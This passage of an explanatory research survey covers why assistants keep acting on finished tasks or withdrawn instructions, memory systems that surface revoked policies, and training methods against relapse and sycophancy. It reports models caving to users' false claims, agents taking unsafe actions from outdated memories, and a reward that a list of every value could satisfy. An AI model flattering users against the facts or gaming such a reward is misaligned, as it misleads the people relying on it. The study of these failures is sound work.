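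In these tasks, every earlier message from the user still applies at the end, so the tasks don't measure whether a model can stop using information that no longer applies. But the models' reliance on early guesses fits the earlier example of an assistant that invents a deadline and keeps relying on it.

Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when things go wrong, ideally after asking the model to combine everything they have said into one instruction. In the grant example, a new conversation would remove the old task but also the nut allergy, and a summary of everything the user had said might keep both.

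### Finding the turn that caused the problem

Another option is to remove only the harmful part of the conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* on the same kinds of task, with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replayed 2,973 finished conversations, keeping the user's messages but replacing each of the assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The final answers improved by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

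The researchers also replaced the assistant's replies one at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done much worse than with a complete instruction. Most replacements made no difference, but in 63.7% of the conversations, replacing at least one of the replies improved the final answer. Because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, some of the improvements could have been luck, though in a check on Qwen3-14B, editing a reply helped more than rerunning the conversation. If the same holds for the grant conversation, one or two of the assistant's replies, such as the one with the invented deadline, might account for most of the trouble.

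Li and colleagues had to try each position one at a time. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) introduces Loci, a method that estimates which turn the assistant misread. It starts when the user rejects a proposal. Suppose an assistant looking for flights has recorded three requirements: "before 6 p.m.", "direct" and "under £200". The user rejects the only flight that meets all three, so at least one requirement must be wrong. For every other flight the user might want, Loci works out which requirements would be wrong.

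If each requirement has a 90% chance of being right, then in the simplest version of the method the remaining flights get these weights:

| Flight | Requirements it breaks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | "before 6 p.m." | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| B | "before 6 p.m." | 0.081 |
| C | "direct" | 0.081 |
| D | all three | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 |

Dividing each weight by the total, 0.244, gives the probability $b(x)$ that the user wants flight $x$. The probability that requirement $i$ is wrong is then the combined probability of the flights that break it:

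$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,[1 - \ell_i(x)]$$

Here $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if flight $x$ meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The probability is 67% for "before 6 p.m.", 34% for "direct" and 0.4% for "under £200". Loci drops a requirement if this probability is high, asks the user about it if the probability is moderate, and otherwise carries on.

Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on a guessing game in which Llama 3.1 8B asked yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden item. After a wrong guess, the model needed an average of 8.1 more interactions to reach the right answer with Loci, 20.2 when it checked its earlier conclusions one by one from the latest, and 41.8 when it started over. Starting over took the longest because it discarded every answer the user had given, whereas Laban and colleagues recommend keeping that information when restarting.

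Loci assumes that what the user wants never changes, though Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that a rejection may instead mean that the user has changed their mind. This assumption limits Loci's use for finished tasks. The assistant was right to record "the user is drafting an application" at the time, so Loci has no misread turn to find. If it asked the user to confirm that they had been drafting one, they would say yes, and the outdated information would stay. A version for finished tasks would have to ask whether each piece of information is still true.

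### How saved memory works

Saved memory carries information from one conversation to another. Systems differ in the details, but a typical one works like this:

1. A language model reads the conversation and writes down facts that seem worth keeping. From the grant conversation it might store "The user is preparing a grant application" and "The user has a nut allergy".
2. When a new fact arrives, the system compares it with the stored ones. It may add the new fact, overwrite an old one, or keep the old one and mark it as no longer valid.
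3. When the user sends a message, the system searches for stored entries with a similar meaning and retrieves the closest matches. Some products instead supply a general profile of the user every time.
4. The software places the text of those entries in the context window along with the user's message.

The entry about the application can remain in memory after the task is finished. The user may submit the application without telling the assistant. If they do write "all done", the model that extracts facts may treat this as small talk. Or it may store "The user submitted a grant application" as a separate entry and leave the old one in place.

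In the original conversation, the assistant can tell that the application is finished because the user says "submitted it an hour ago" right before the dinner question. In a new conversation a month later, it may see only the saved memory "The user is preparing a grant application", in the present tense and with no date. Even a model that handles updates perfectly couldn't tell that this was out of date, so improving how models read their context can't solve the problem alone.

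### Memories that don't belong in the reply

Accurate memories can also be intrusive. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *OP-Bench*, using 1,700 questions based on the long chat histories of 20 people. They combined six models with four memory systems. Overall scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than for the same model without it.

The part of the benchmark closest to the grant example uses questions that have nothing to do with the stored information, or only seem to. A score of 100 means that the replies contained no unneeded personal references. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

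| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Questions that only seem related |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 36.6 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 |

A model without memory has almost nothing personal to bring up, so its near-perfect score is less informative than the differences between the memory systems. The three more elaborate systems caused more unneeded references than simple retrieval did, and they didn't always remember more. On a separate memory test, Mem0 answered only 6.1% of questions correctly, compared with 48.7% for simple retrieval.

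Hu and colleagues found that the systems retrieved memories even when none was relevant. The models then gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the question, adjusted for length. Reordering, filtering or compressing the memories brought only limited improvement and often made useful personalisation worse.

For the dinner question, a good relevance filter could be enough. "What should I cook tonight?" is closer in meaning to "The user has a nut allergy" than to anything about a grant, so the filter could keep the allergy and leave out the application without any information about whether the task was finished. It would fail if the user asked for help planning the week. An unfinished application would be highly relevant to that request, so the system would need a record that this one was finished.

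### Marking a memory as outdated

Some memory systems do mark old facts as no longer valid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether such a mark has any effect in five systems that developers use to build agents. They stored a withdrawn company policy, such as one allowing a software release after a single review, together with its replacement. An agent then received an ordinary question about the subject, along with whatever the memory system returned, and chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

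Two setups returned the withdrawn policy even though they had marked it. Graphiti did so by default, while Mem0 did so only after the researchers had switched off its built-in filter. Both ranked the old policy above the new one in every scenario. With nine models and nine scenarios, the researchers ran 1,620 trials for each of these conditions:

| Protection | Trials in which the agent took the unsafe action |
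|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| A check on the action the agent had chosen | 18.1% |
| A filter that removes withdrawn facts before the agent sees them | 0% |

The instruction helped little because the agent saw only the text of the two policies, without dates or marks, and couldn't tell which was outdated. Zhu's reminder, which named the cancelled coding requirement, had a larger effect, although the tasks are very different.

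The filter's perfect score depends on the marks being there. In the trials above, the researchers had made sure the old policy was marked or deleted. When they gave the systems ordinary text describing the change of policy, Graphiti marked the old policy in four of nine scenarios and Zep, another of the systems, in six. The other three systems never marked it. A user who writes "all done" gives a memory system much less information than a text announcing a new policy does, so the system would probably miss many finished tasks.

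Shen and colleagues also built a guard that looks for contradictions among the facts a system returns and withholds the older one. An early version treated the order of the search results as a sign of age. On one system without dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the old one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both facts if it can't determine which is older. The guard works only when the system returns both facts, so it couldn't help if the system had stored only that the user was preparing an application.

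### Memories that lose the update

A memory system can also lose the new fact entirely. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) used 78 questions about facts that had changed over several conversations. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly when it could read the full conversations, but 77% when it had to rely on notes of at most 300 characters, which it rewrote after each conversation.

Longer notes didn't seem to help. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about two conversations to 48, and it stayed at 28% when Patel allowed notes 24 times as long. This part of the study used only 25 questions, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Patel also trained a small model to keep better notes.

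Most of the errors came from missing information. For example, when asked where a friend called Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. If the notes left out the grant application entirely, that would do no harm when the user asks about dinner. The risk is that they keep "preparing a grant application", which came up in six turns, and drop "submitted", which came up once. Patel's results don't show how often that happens.

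Commercial products have become better at updating outdated context but still make mistakes. According to Patel, OpenAI reports that its memory system updates it correctly in 75.1% of tests, up from 9.4% in 2024, and Google says in its documentation that changes to a Gemini user's profile can take days to appear.

Users can fix some of these errors themselves. When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in 2024, it let people view and delete individual memories, switch the feature off, or open a temporary chat that doesn't use it. Deleting the entry about the application would solve the problem, but only a user who knows the entry exists can do that. Switching memory off would also stop the chatbot from using the entry about the nut allergy. Jain and colleagues suggest that chatbots show which memories they used for each reply, so that a user could trace an odd remark about an application to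 the entry and delete it.

Developers could also change how they word the entries. To test this, researchers could ask the dinner question in a new conversation with one of three entries in memory: "The user is preparing a grant application", "On 2 March, the user was preparing a grant application" or "The user submitted a grant application on 3 March". If the second entry led to far fewer references to unfinished work than the first, adding dates would be an easy improvement that works even when the user never says the task is finished.

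## Training a model to stop acting on withdrawn requests

Reminders and memory filters have to run on every message, while training changes the model itself. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to stop following rules that a user had withdrawn. The rules were about formatting, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase, and the user always said which one to drop. "All done" leaves the assistant much more to work out, so these results are closer to a best case for the grant example.

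### Two sets of rules

At each turn, the user may add a rule, change one, withdraw one, or digress and come back. Varshney and Yadav generate these conversations from scripts, so a program always knows the correct state. The state has two parts. The active set $A_t$ contains the rules in force after turn $t$, and the tombstone set $R_t$ contains those the user has withdrawn or replaced. For example:

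| The user writes | Active set | Tombstone set |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarise my project in three bullet points and end with 'Thank you for reading'." | three bullets; closing phrase | empty |
| "Drop the closing phrase. Now summarise the budget." | three bullets | closing phrase |
| "Make it five bullets from now on. Summarise the aims." | five bullets | closing phrase; three bullets |

Each rule $c$ has a small program that returns 1 if the reply $y_t$ satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. Persistence is the share of active rules that the reply satisfies, and relapse is the share of tombstoned rules that it satisfies:

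$$\text{persistence}_t = \frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{c \in A_t} \text{check}_c(y_t) \qquad \text{relapse}_t = \frac{1}{|R_t|}\sum_{c \in R_t} \text{check}_c(y_t)$$

Suppose the last reply has five bullets and ends with "Thank you for reading". Persistence is 100%, because the reply satisfies the only active rule. Relapse is 50%, because it also satisfies one of the two tombstoned rules. A conversation counts as successful only if every reply satisfies all the active rules and none of the tombstoned ones.

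A reply can satisfy an old rule by accident. For instance, about 95% of ordinary replies avoid the word "very", so its absence doesn't show that the model is still obeying a withdrawn ban on the word. Relapse therefore leaves out any kind of rule that more than 10% of ordinary replies satisfy.

Before any training, Llama satisfied 79% of active rules in 240 test conversations and relapsed on 11% of withdrawn rules. Instructing it to write down the current state before each reply raised the relapse rate to 16% and cut the share of successful conversations from 27.5% to 8.8%. Only 0.3% of the states it wrote were correct.

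### The three stages

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to summarise a conversation as a list of active and withdrawn rules, and to write a reply that fits a given list. The original model writes the example replies, and the checking programs keep only those that satisfy every active rule. The 9,238 training examples also include some single requests with formatting rules.

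The second stage is self-training. For each turn of a new conversation, the model writes a state and then a reply. The turn becomes a training example only if the state is exactly right and the reply satisfies every active rule and doesn't relapse. This check kept 9,920 of 11,243 turns. Relapse was the most common reason for rejection (887 turns), followed by breaking an active rule (411) and a wrong state (158).

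The third stage uses DPO. The self-trained model writes several replies at the same point in a conversation, and the researchers pair a chosen reply that passes the full check with a rejected one that follows a withdrawn rule. In up to 30% of the pairs, the rejected reply breaks an active rule instead. DPO alone only widens the gap in probability between the two replies, so the researchers added a term that keeps the chosen reply's probability high. This stage used 931 pairs and took 17 minutes on two graphics processors.

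### Writing the right state and disobeying it

The table gives the results for Llama. "Familiar rules" belong to the 12 kinds used in training, and the mixed set adds six kinds that the model never trained on.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Relapse, familiar rules | Relapse, mixed set | Persistence, mixed set | Successful conversations, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.0% | 13.0% | 79.9% | 29.0% |
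| After self-training | 25.8% | 24.6% | 85.3% | 32.7% |
| After the preference stage | 4.2% | 9.4% | 83.4% | 37.0% |

With familiar rules, the self-trained model wrote the correct state on 92% of turns, including which rules the user had withdrawn. Yet it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as the untrained model. The 8% of turns with a wrong state are too few to explain most of this. The preference stage cut relapse sharply, but the written states were about as accurate as before, at 89%. Varshney and Yadav conclude that tracking a state and obeying it are separate skills, and that self-training taught only the tracking.

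The mixed set supports this conclusion less clearly, because the self-trained model wrote the correct state on only 51% of turns there. It may have relapsed in some cases because it failed to detect that a rule had ended. The drop from 92% to 51% also suggests that the tracking skill doesn't extend easily to new kinds of rule, let alone to finished tasks.

Self-training may have failed to reduce relapse because it only shows the model good replies. Leaving out some positive constants and the extra term, the two methods change the model's parameters in these directions:

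$$\begin{aligned}
\text{fine-tuning:} \quad & \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \\
\text{DPO:} \quad & \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)
\end{aligned}$$

Fine-tuning makes everything about the good reply $y_w$ more likely, and good replies mostly have in common that they obey formatting rules. DPO also makes everything about the rejected reply $y_l$ less likely. If both replies obey the active rules, the two effects on obeying those rules largely cancel, and the model learns from the remaining difference, which is whether the reply follows the withdrawn rule.

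This doesn't explain why relapse rose. Varshney and Yadav suggest that as a model gets better at obeying rules, it also obeys withdrawn ones more. In support of this, training on single requests, where nobody withdraws anything, raised Llama's relapse from 13.0% to 16.4%.

The increase did not appear in Qwen, whose relapse rate on the mixed set was 23.0% before training, 22.0% after self-training and 14.4% after the preference stage. The preference stage did better than self-training in both models, in a second training run with Llama, and with new wordings of the rules. The improvement over the untrained model was less certain, because in the second Llama run relapse fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero.

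### Which pairs matter

Varshney and Yadav repeated the preference stage on Llama with different pairs:

| Pairs used | Relapse, mixed set | Persistence, mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| None (self-training only) | 24.6% | 85.3% |
| The usual pairs, with half of the labels swapped | 24.2% | 84.9% |
| Only pairs about active rules | 28.4% | 88.1% |
| Only pairs about withdrawn rules | 14.2% | 82.7% |
| Both kinds | 9.4% | 83.4% |

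Swapping half of the labels removed the benefit, so the benefit did not come from extra training on similar text. Training only on pairs about active rules made relapse worse, which again links better obedience to more relapse. Most of the benefit came from the pairs about withdrawn rules. Adding the pairs about active rules helped further, but it also made the training set about 40% larger, which may explain part of the gain.

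This suggests that general training in following instructions could make an assistant more likely to keep working on a task the user has finished. To prevent this, the training data would need examples in which the rejected reply continues a finished task.

### The cost to other abilities

The trained model scored lower on other instruction-following tests. IFEval uses single requests with checkable rules, and Multi-IF adds rules over three turns without withdrawing any. The first two training stages lowered the IFEval score by 5.8 points, and the preference stage lowered it by another 0.7.

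The researchers tried to recover some of this ability by averaging the parameters of the trained and untrained models:

$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\text{untrained}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{untrained}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the trained model, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it lies halfway between the two.

| Version | Relapse, mixed set | Successful conversations, mixed set | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn |
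|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.0% | 29.0% | 72.5% | 40.0% |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.2% | 41.3% | 70.6% | 40.7% |
| $\alpha = 0.75$ | 12.5% | 39.7% | 68.6% | 37.4% |
| Trained ($\alpha = 1$) | 9.4% | 37.0% | 66.0% | 33.6% |

The halfway model had the most successful conversations and nearly recovered its general ability, but the reduction in relapse disappeared. It succeeded more often because it was better at following the active rules. Mixing ordinary instruction data into the training might avoid this trade-off, but Varshney and Yadav didn't try it.

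### Why naming a withdrawn rule helped in one study and hurt in another

Varshney and Yadav also tested the untrained Llama with two ledgers, which a program inserted before every user message. One listed only the rules in force, and the other added the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading. The relapse rate was 14.8% with the first ledger and 38.0% with the second. In Zhu's coding study, however, a one-sentence note that named the withdrawn requirement reduced relapse.

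| | Varshney and Yadav | Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Withdrawn rules | Formatting rules, sometimes several | One extra helper function in Python code |
| Conversation | Four to eight turns, with a reply to each | User messages only, then one answer |
| How the model learns what no longer applies | A "do not follow" list before every message | One reminder sentence |
| Relapse without and with the withdrawn rule named | 14.8% and 38.0% | 13.5% and 8.7% |

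Varshney and Yadav argue that any prominent mention of a withdrawn rule, even a negative one, prompts a small model to follow it. But Zhu's note also named the requirement, and in Varshney and Yadav's own tests, a model trained to list withdrawn rules in its state relapsed no more often than one trained to list only active rules (25.4% and 27.6% after the first stage). *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested 2,500 prompts that ask for a single word and likewise found that naming a forbidden word sometimes makes a model more likely to say it, but usually doesn't.

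The wording seems a more likely reason. The list repeats each withdrawn rule as an instruction, in the same form as the rules still in force, and only the heading cancels it. Some of the rules are themselves prohibitions, so the model may have to interpret something like "Do not follow: use no commas". Zhu's note has the rule and its cancellation in one sentence, which states that the earlier requirement "has been revoked", followed by an instruction to follow the latest requirements. The list also appears before every message, while the note appears only once.

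The studies differ in too many ways to settle this. Zhu's prompts were in Chinese, the models came from different developers, and a formatting rule affects a whole reply, whereas a helper function is a separate piece of code. The model's earlier replies in Varshney and Yadav's conversations also follow the old rule, which could encourage relapse, but those replies appeared with both ledgers, so they can't explain the increase by themselves. Testing both wordings with both models on both tasks would separate these explanations.

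Until someone does that, a plain statement such as "The user submitted the grant application today" seems safer than an entry under "Finished tasks: do not mention".

Varshney and Yadav's ledger of active rules also did worse than Zhu's compiled specification, which eliminated relapse. This is probably because Zhu's specification replaced the conversation, while the ledger left the old instructions in place.

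### Learning from a model that sees only what still applies

Another approach is to train a model to answer as it would if the outdated text weren't there. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed one such method, Intent-OPSD, in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. They first tested eight models on problems in which the user considers a change. For example, someone asks the price of four bags, wonders about buying two instead, and then accepts or rejects the idea. Average accuracy was 55.4% when no change was raised, 49.9% when the user accepted the change and 47.4% when they rejected it. Some of the drop came from the extra conversation itself, since clarifications that changed nothing lowered accuracy to 51.0%. But in a larger group of ten models, 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected detail.

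Intent-OPSD uses two copies of the same model. The student reads the whole conversation $H$ and writes an answer $\hat{y}$. The teacher, which doesn't change during training, reads only a single message $c$ with the requirements still in force. At each token of the student's answer, training brings the student's probabilities for the next token closer to the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{t} \text{JS}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid H, \hat{y}_{<t}),\; \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)$$

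JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Across four small and medium-sized models, average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 51.1%, compared with 47.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. The largest advantage over fine-tuning came when users had accepted a change (50.9% compared with 43.0%). When users had rejected a change, the two methods did about equally well (38.6% and 39.1%), but in one case, Qwen3-8B on maths problems, training lowered accuracy from 37.9% to 23.3%.

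For the grant example, the teacher could be given "I have a nut allergy. What should I cook tonight?" while the student is given all seven messages. This wouldn't require collecting any bad replies. But if the teacher answers everyone who asks about dinner as if they were in a hurry, the student would learn to do that too.

### Reinforcement learning with changing facts

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for using current information without showing it an ideal reply. The studies here use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each receives a reward $R_i$. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's:

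$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Patel used this method to train Qwen2.5-3B to update its notes. In a typical exercise, the user says they live in Chicago, chats about other things, and later says they have moved to Atlanta. The model then has to answer where the user lives, using only its notes. The average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97. Training stopped automatically after 175 steps, because when every answer in a group is right, none scores above the group's average and the model has nothing left to learn from.

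On 78 questions from more realistic conversations, correct answers rose from 7 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). This is weak evidence because it comes from one training run and a difference of six questions. Even if the trained model kept all seven of the original correct answers, an exact test would give a p-value of about 0.03, and the p-value would be higher if it lost any.

The reward in this run also checked only whether the answer contained the current value. "You moved from Chicago to Atlanta" would earn the full reward, and so would a list of every city the user mentioned. Patel's system has an optional penalty for naming an old value, but the reported run didn't use it. A similar reward for the grant example would accept any good recipe, even one ending with "so you can get back to the application". A penalty should apply only when a reply treats the application as unfinished, not to every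 mention of it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, combined GRPO with the idea of a model that sees only the current facts. Their method, RLSTA, adds two rewards. An answer scores 1 if it is correct, plus a smaller amount that depends on how likely the original model would be to write it after reading all the correct information in one message. The researchers trained four small models on maths conversations. The table gives accuracy on problems where the user first states some wrong numbers and then corrects them one by one:

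| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% | 69.4% | 52.2% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.4% | 80.9% | 80.1% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.5% | 51.9% | 36.8% | 62.0% | 64.0% |

Plain GRPO provided most of the improvement. DPO reduced accuracy in all four models, although it was the stage that worked in StateWise. The way the preference pairs were built may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues took each chosen reply from a single-message version of the problem and attached it to a conversation the model had not seen when it wrote the reply, so the chosen and rejected replies could differ in many ways besides the mistake. In StateWise, the same model wrote both replies at the same point in the same conversation.

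DPO may have a more general problem. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that an untrained Llama model's average score fell by 1.04 points between the first and second turns of a conversation, while versions trained with DPO lost 1.41 to 1.78. The proposed explanation is that DPO teaches a model to stick to its first answer. But a version trained only by fine-tuning lost 1.45 points, so DPO is probably not the only cause.

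### Do larger models have the same gap?

The training studies used small and medium-sized models, and stronger ones may rarely return to a request the user has explicitly withdrawn. But they can still have trouble both tracking a change of task and acting on it. Tack and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on database queries in conversations where the user had twice finished a related task and moved on. Accuracy was 65%, compared with 80% when the request came in a single message. Accuracy in these conversations rose to 75% when each message also stated in full what the user currently wanted, so losing track of the request seems to explain about two-thirds of the loss. The other five points were lost even with the full statement, although with 100 problems, a gap that small could be chance.

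### A proposal for finished-task pairs

The following design is an untested proposal that adapts StateWise's pairs to the grant conversation. All the pairs would start from the same drafting turns and differ only in the user's last message, except for one case where the user mentions a night shift earlier.

| Situation | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| The user has submitted the application and asks about dinner | A recipe without nuts | The same kind of recipe, "so you can get back to the application" |
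| The same message | A recipe without nuts | A recipe with walnuts |
| The user has finished only the budget table and asks about dinner | A recipe, with or without a mention of the remaining work | A recipe and congratulations on submitting the application |
| The user has submitted the application but leaves for a night shift at eight | A quick recipe | A slow risotto |
| The user has submitted the application and asks what the budget total was | The total | A reply that the application is finished, without the total |

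Only the first row corresponds to relapse. The others are there to stop the model from learning to ignore everything said before "all done". Park and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to choose a candidate, then tested it on logic problems in which the user withdraws a statement. It became 23.4 percentage points better at keeping answers that were still right, but 12.4 points worse at changing answers that were now wrong. Any test of finished-task training should therefore measure both errors.

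As in StateWise, the model being trained should write both replies in a pair, so that they differ as little as possible apart from the mistake. This could take many samples if the mistake is rare. Collecting 663 rejected replies, the number of relapse pairs in StateWise, would take about 2,700 samples if a quarter of replies contained the mistake, but about 66,000 if only 1% did. For a strong assistant, researchers might have to add the faulty phrase to good replies by hand. The model could then learn to avoid that phrase while still assuming that the user is busy.

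Checking the replies would also be harder than in StateWise. The scripts would supply the correct status, but people or another model would have to judge each reply against it. A quick recipe alone shouldn't count as a mistake, since assistants often suggest one anyway. Researchers could follow StateWise's rule about accidental matches by first asking the dinner question without any history, then counting as mistakes only remarks that almost never appear in those replies.

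The test conversations should involve other tasks, such as planning a holiday or preparing for an exam, and other ways of saying that something is over, such as "sent it off this morning". Otherwise, the model might improve only because it has learned what to do after the words "all done".

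## Training against sycophancy and unwarranted assumptions

An assistant trained to stop treating finished tasks as unfinished would probably also be trained against sycophancy. The two could conflict, because training against sycophancy mostly teaches models to resist false claims but may also make them slower to accept true ones. Users know their own situation better than the model does, so it should normally accept a statement like "I've submitted it", but not a claim that 7 × 8 is 54.

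### Examples that make the user's opinion irrelevant

In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues published a simple method for reducing sycophancy that researchers still use as a comparison. They generated questions about whether a claim is true, each including a user's opinion on the claim. The opinion is unrelated to the right answer, so a model trained on these examples learns to ignore it. According to *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), fine-tuning on these examples made models much less sycophantic on test prompts outside the training data.

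A later method, described in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), trains a model on its own replies. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then add a sentence in which the user prefers a wrong option, and train the model to reply as it did before. They use fresh replies from the same model because replies from an older model could also teach it the older model's weaknesses. They measure how often the model picks the option the user suggested, and how accurate it is when the user suggests nothing.

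In those pairs, the user is always wrong. Training data in which the user is always right can cause the opposite problem. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model that was trained on arithmetic problems in which the user gives a correct answer and the assistant confirms it, and that learned to confirm wrong answers too. Neither kind of data gives a model practice in telling when the user is right.

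Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tested whether such training makes models reject true statements. They took 1,000 cases in which a model had answered a question wrongly and added a hesitant user who suggests the right answer. The table compares how often Qwen2.5-7B accepted these corrections with how often it answered truthfully when a question contained a user's mistake:

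| Method | Truthful despite the user's mistake | Accepted a valid correction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step, no training | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning on data of Wei's kind | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART, the researchers' own method | 50.3% | 79.6% |

When the user made no mistake, the untrained model answered truthfully 56.7% of the time, so SMART reversed most of the drop in truthfulness that the mistake caused. Fine-tuning reversed much less of it, and the fine-tuned model rejected more than half of the valid corrections. The study gives no acceptance rate for the untrained model without the step-by-step prompt, so it is uncertain how much fine-tuning lowered acceptance. The other two models showed a similar pattern, accepting 35.2% and 27.4% of valid corrections after fine-tuning.

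SMART rewards the model's reasoning as well as its answer. A search program collects many different lines of reasoning for each question, trying more alternatives where the model is less certain of its next step. Each step then earns a reward equal to the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer:

$$r_t = U_{t-1} - U_t$$

Here $U_t$ is the uncertainty that remains after step $t$, measured as entropy, given what the user said and the reasoning so far. If a step reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.4, it gets a reward of 0.6 before the program rescales the rewards. A correct final answer gets an additional reward of 1. The model gets no reward simply for agreeing or disagreeing, which may be why it kept accepting valid corrections.

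These are small models from 2023 and 2024. The rewards also require questions with known answers, such as whether the user has submitted the application, and a dinner suggestion has no single correct answer.

### Changing the reward

Developers can also correct the score that preference training optimises. Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman did this with a linear probe that detects sycophancy in the reward model's own activity, in work announced in CHAI's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley.) In its simplest form, the corrected reward is

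$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, p(x,y)$$

where $p$ is the probe's reading and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Choosing the best of several replies by the corrected score made several open models less sycophantic.

In the earlier example, a model agrees with a false statement 30% of the time. If 55% of raters prefer agreement, training with $k = 10$ raises that rate to 76%. A penalty of 0.2 on agreeing replies cancels the raters' preference and keeps the rate at 30%, and a penalty of 0.4 lowers it to about 6%. But if the probe responds to any kind of agreement, the penalty also applies when a reply accepts that the user has submitted the application.

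Splitting the reward into parts might avoid this. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained models using GRPO with separate rewards for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the context, keeping a consistent position, not agreeing too readily, and getting the facts right. Sycophancy fell on all their measures in five base models. It also fell by up to 17 percentage points in a test where the user suggests an answer in advance, a form of pressure that the training didn't include.

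In the grant example, the reward for staying faithful to the context should favour a reply that accepts "submitted it", but the reward for not agreeing too readily could penalise that reply. The outcome would depend on how the two rewards were weighted, as it did with the reward signals in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

Corrections at the preference stage may also come too late. Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy was present before that stage, and they recommend screening the pre-training and supervised fine-tuning data as well.

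### Does resisting pressure reduce valid updating?

The most direct test of the trade-off comes from Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and questions from four datasets. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it answered wrongly, it received a reference note with evidence for the right answer. The researchers measured two rates:

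- *Caving* is the share of correct answers that the model abandons under pressure.
- *Valid updating* is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after reading the evidence.

A good model has a low rate of caving and a high rate of valid updating. Before further training, caving averaged 17.1% in Qwen3-8B and 49.9% to 73.6% in the other models, while valid updating averaged 53.7% to 64.1%.

The researchers also presented the same evidence as the user's own opinion, starting with "I think". Valid updating then fell by 7 to 15 percentage points on average, depending on the model. It is reasonable to discount a user's opinion about who composed a concerto, since a reference work is usually more reliable. But the user is normally the best available source on whether they have submitted an application.

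Ma and colleagues then trained each model with DPO in three ways. One set of preference pairs favoured keeping a correct answer under pressure, another favoured updating on evidence, and a third run combined both sets. The table gives the changes in Llama 3.1 8B on EX-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset where the trade-off was especially large:

| Training pairs | Caving | Valid updating, reference note | Valid updating, user's opinion |
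|---|---|---|---|
| Keep correct answers | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Update on evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

All figures are changes in percentage points. Training the model only on resistance made it cave less but also ignore good evidence. Adding the pairs about evidence kept most of the benefit and removed the harm.

The results were less extreme elsewhere. Training on resistance reduced caving in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12, the model also updated less often on valid evidence for at least one way of presenting it. Some of these drops were 3 points or less. On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, Llama 3.1 improved on both measures. After the training, Qwen3-8B, which had rarely caved before, caved more on all four datasets. Training on both sets of pairs together still failed to improve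 both behaviours in seven of the 16 combinations.

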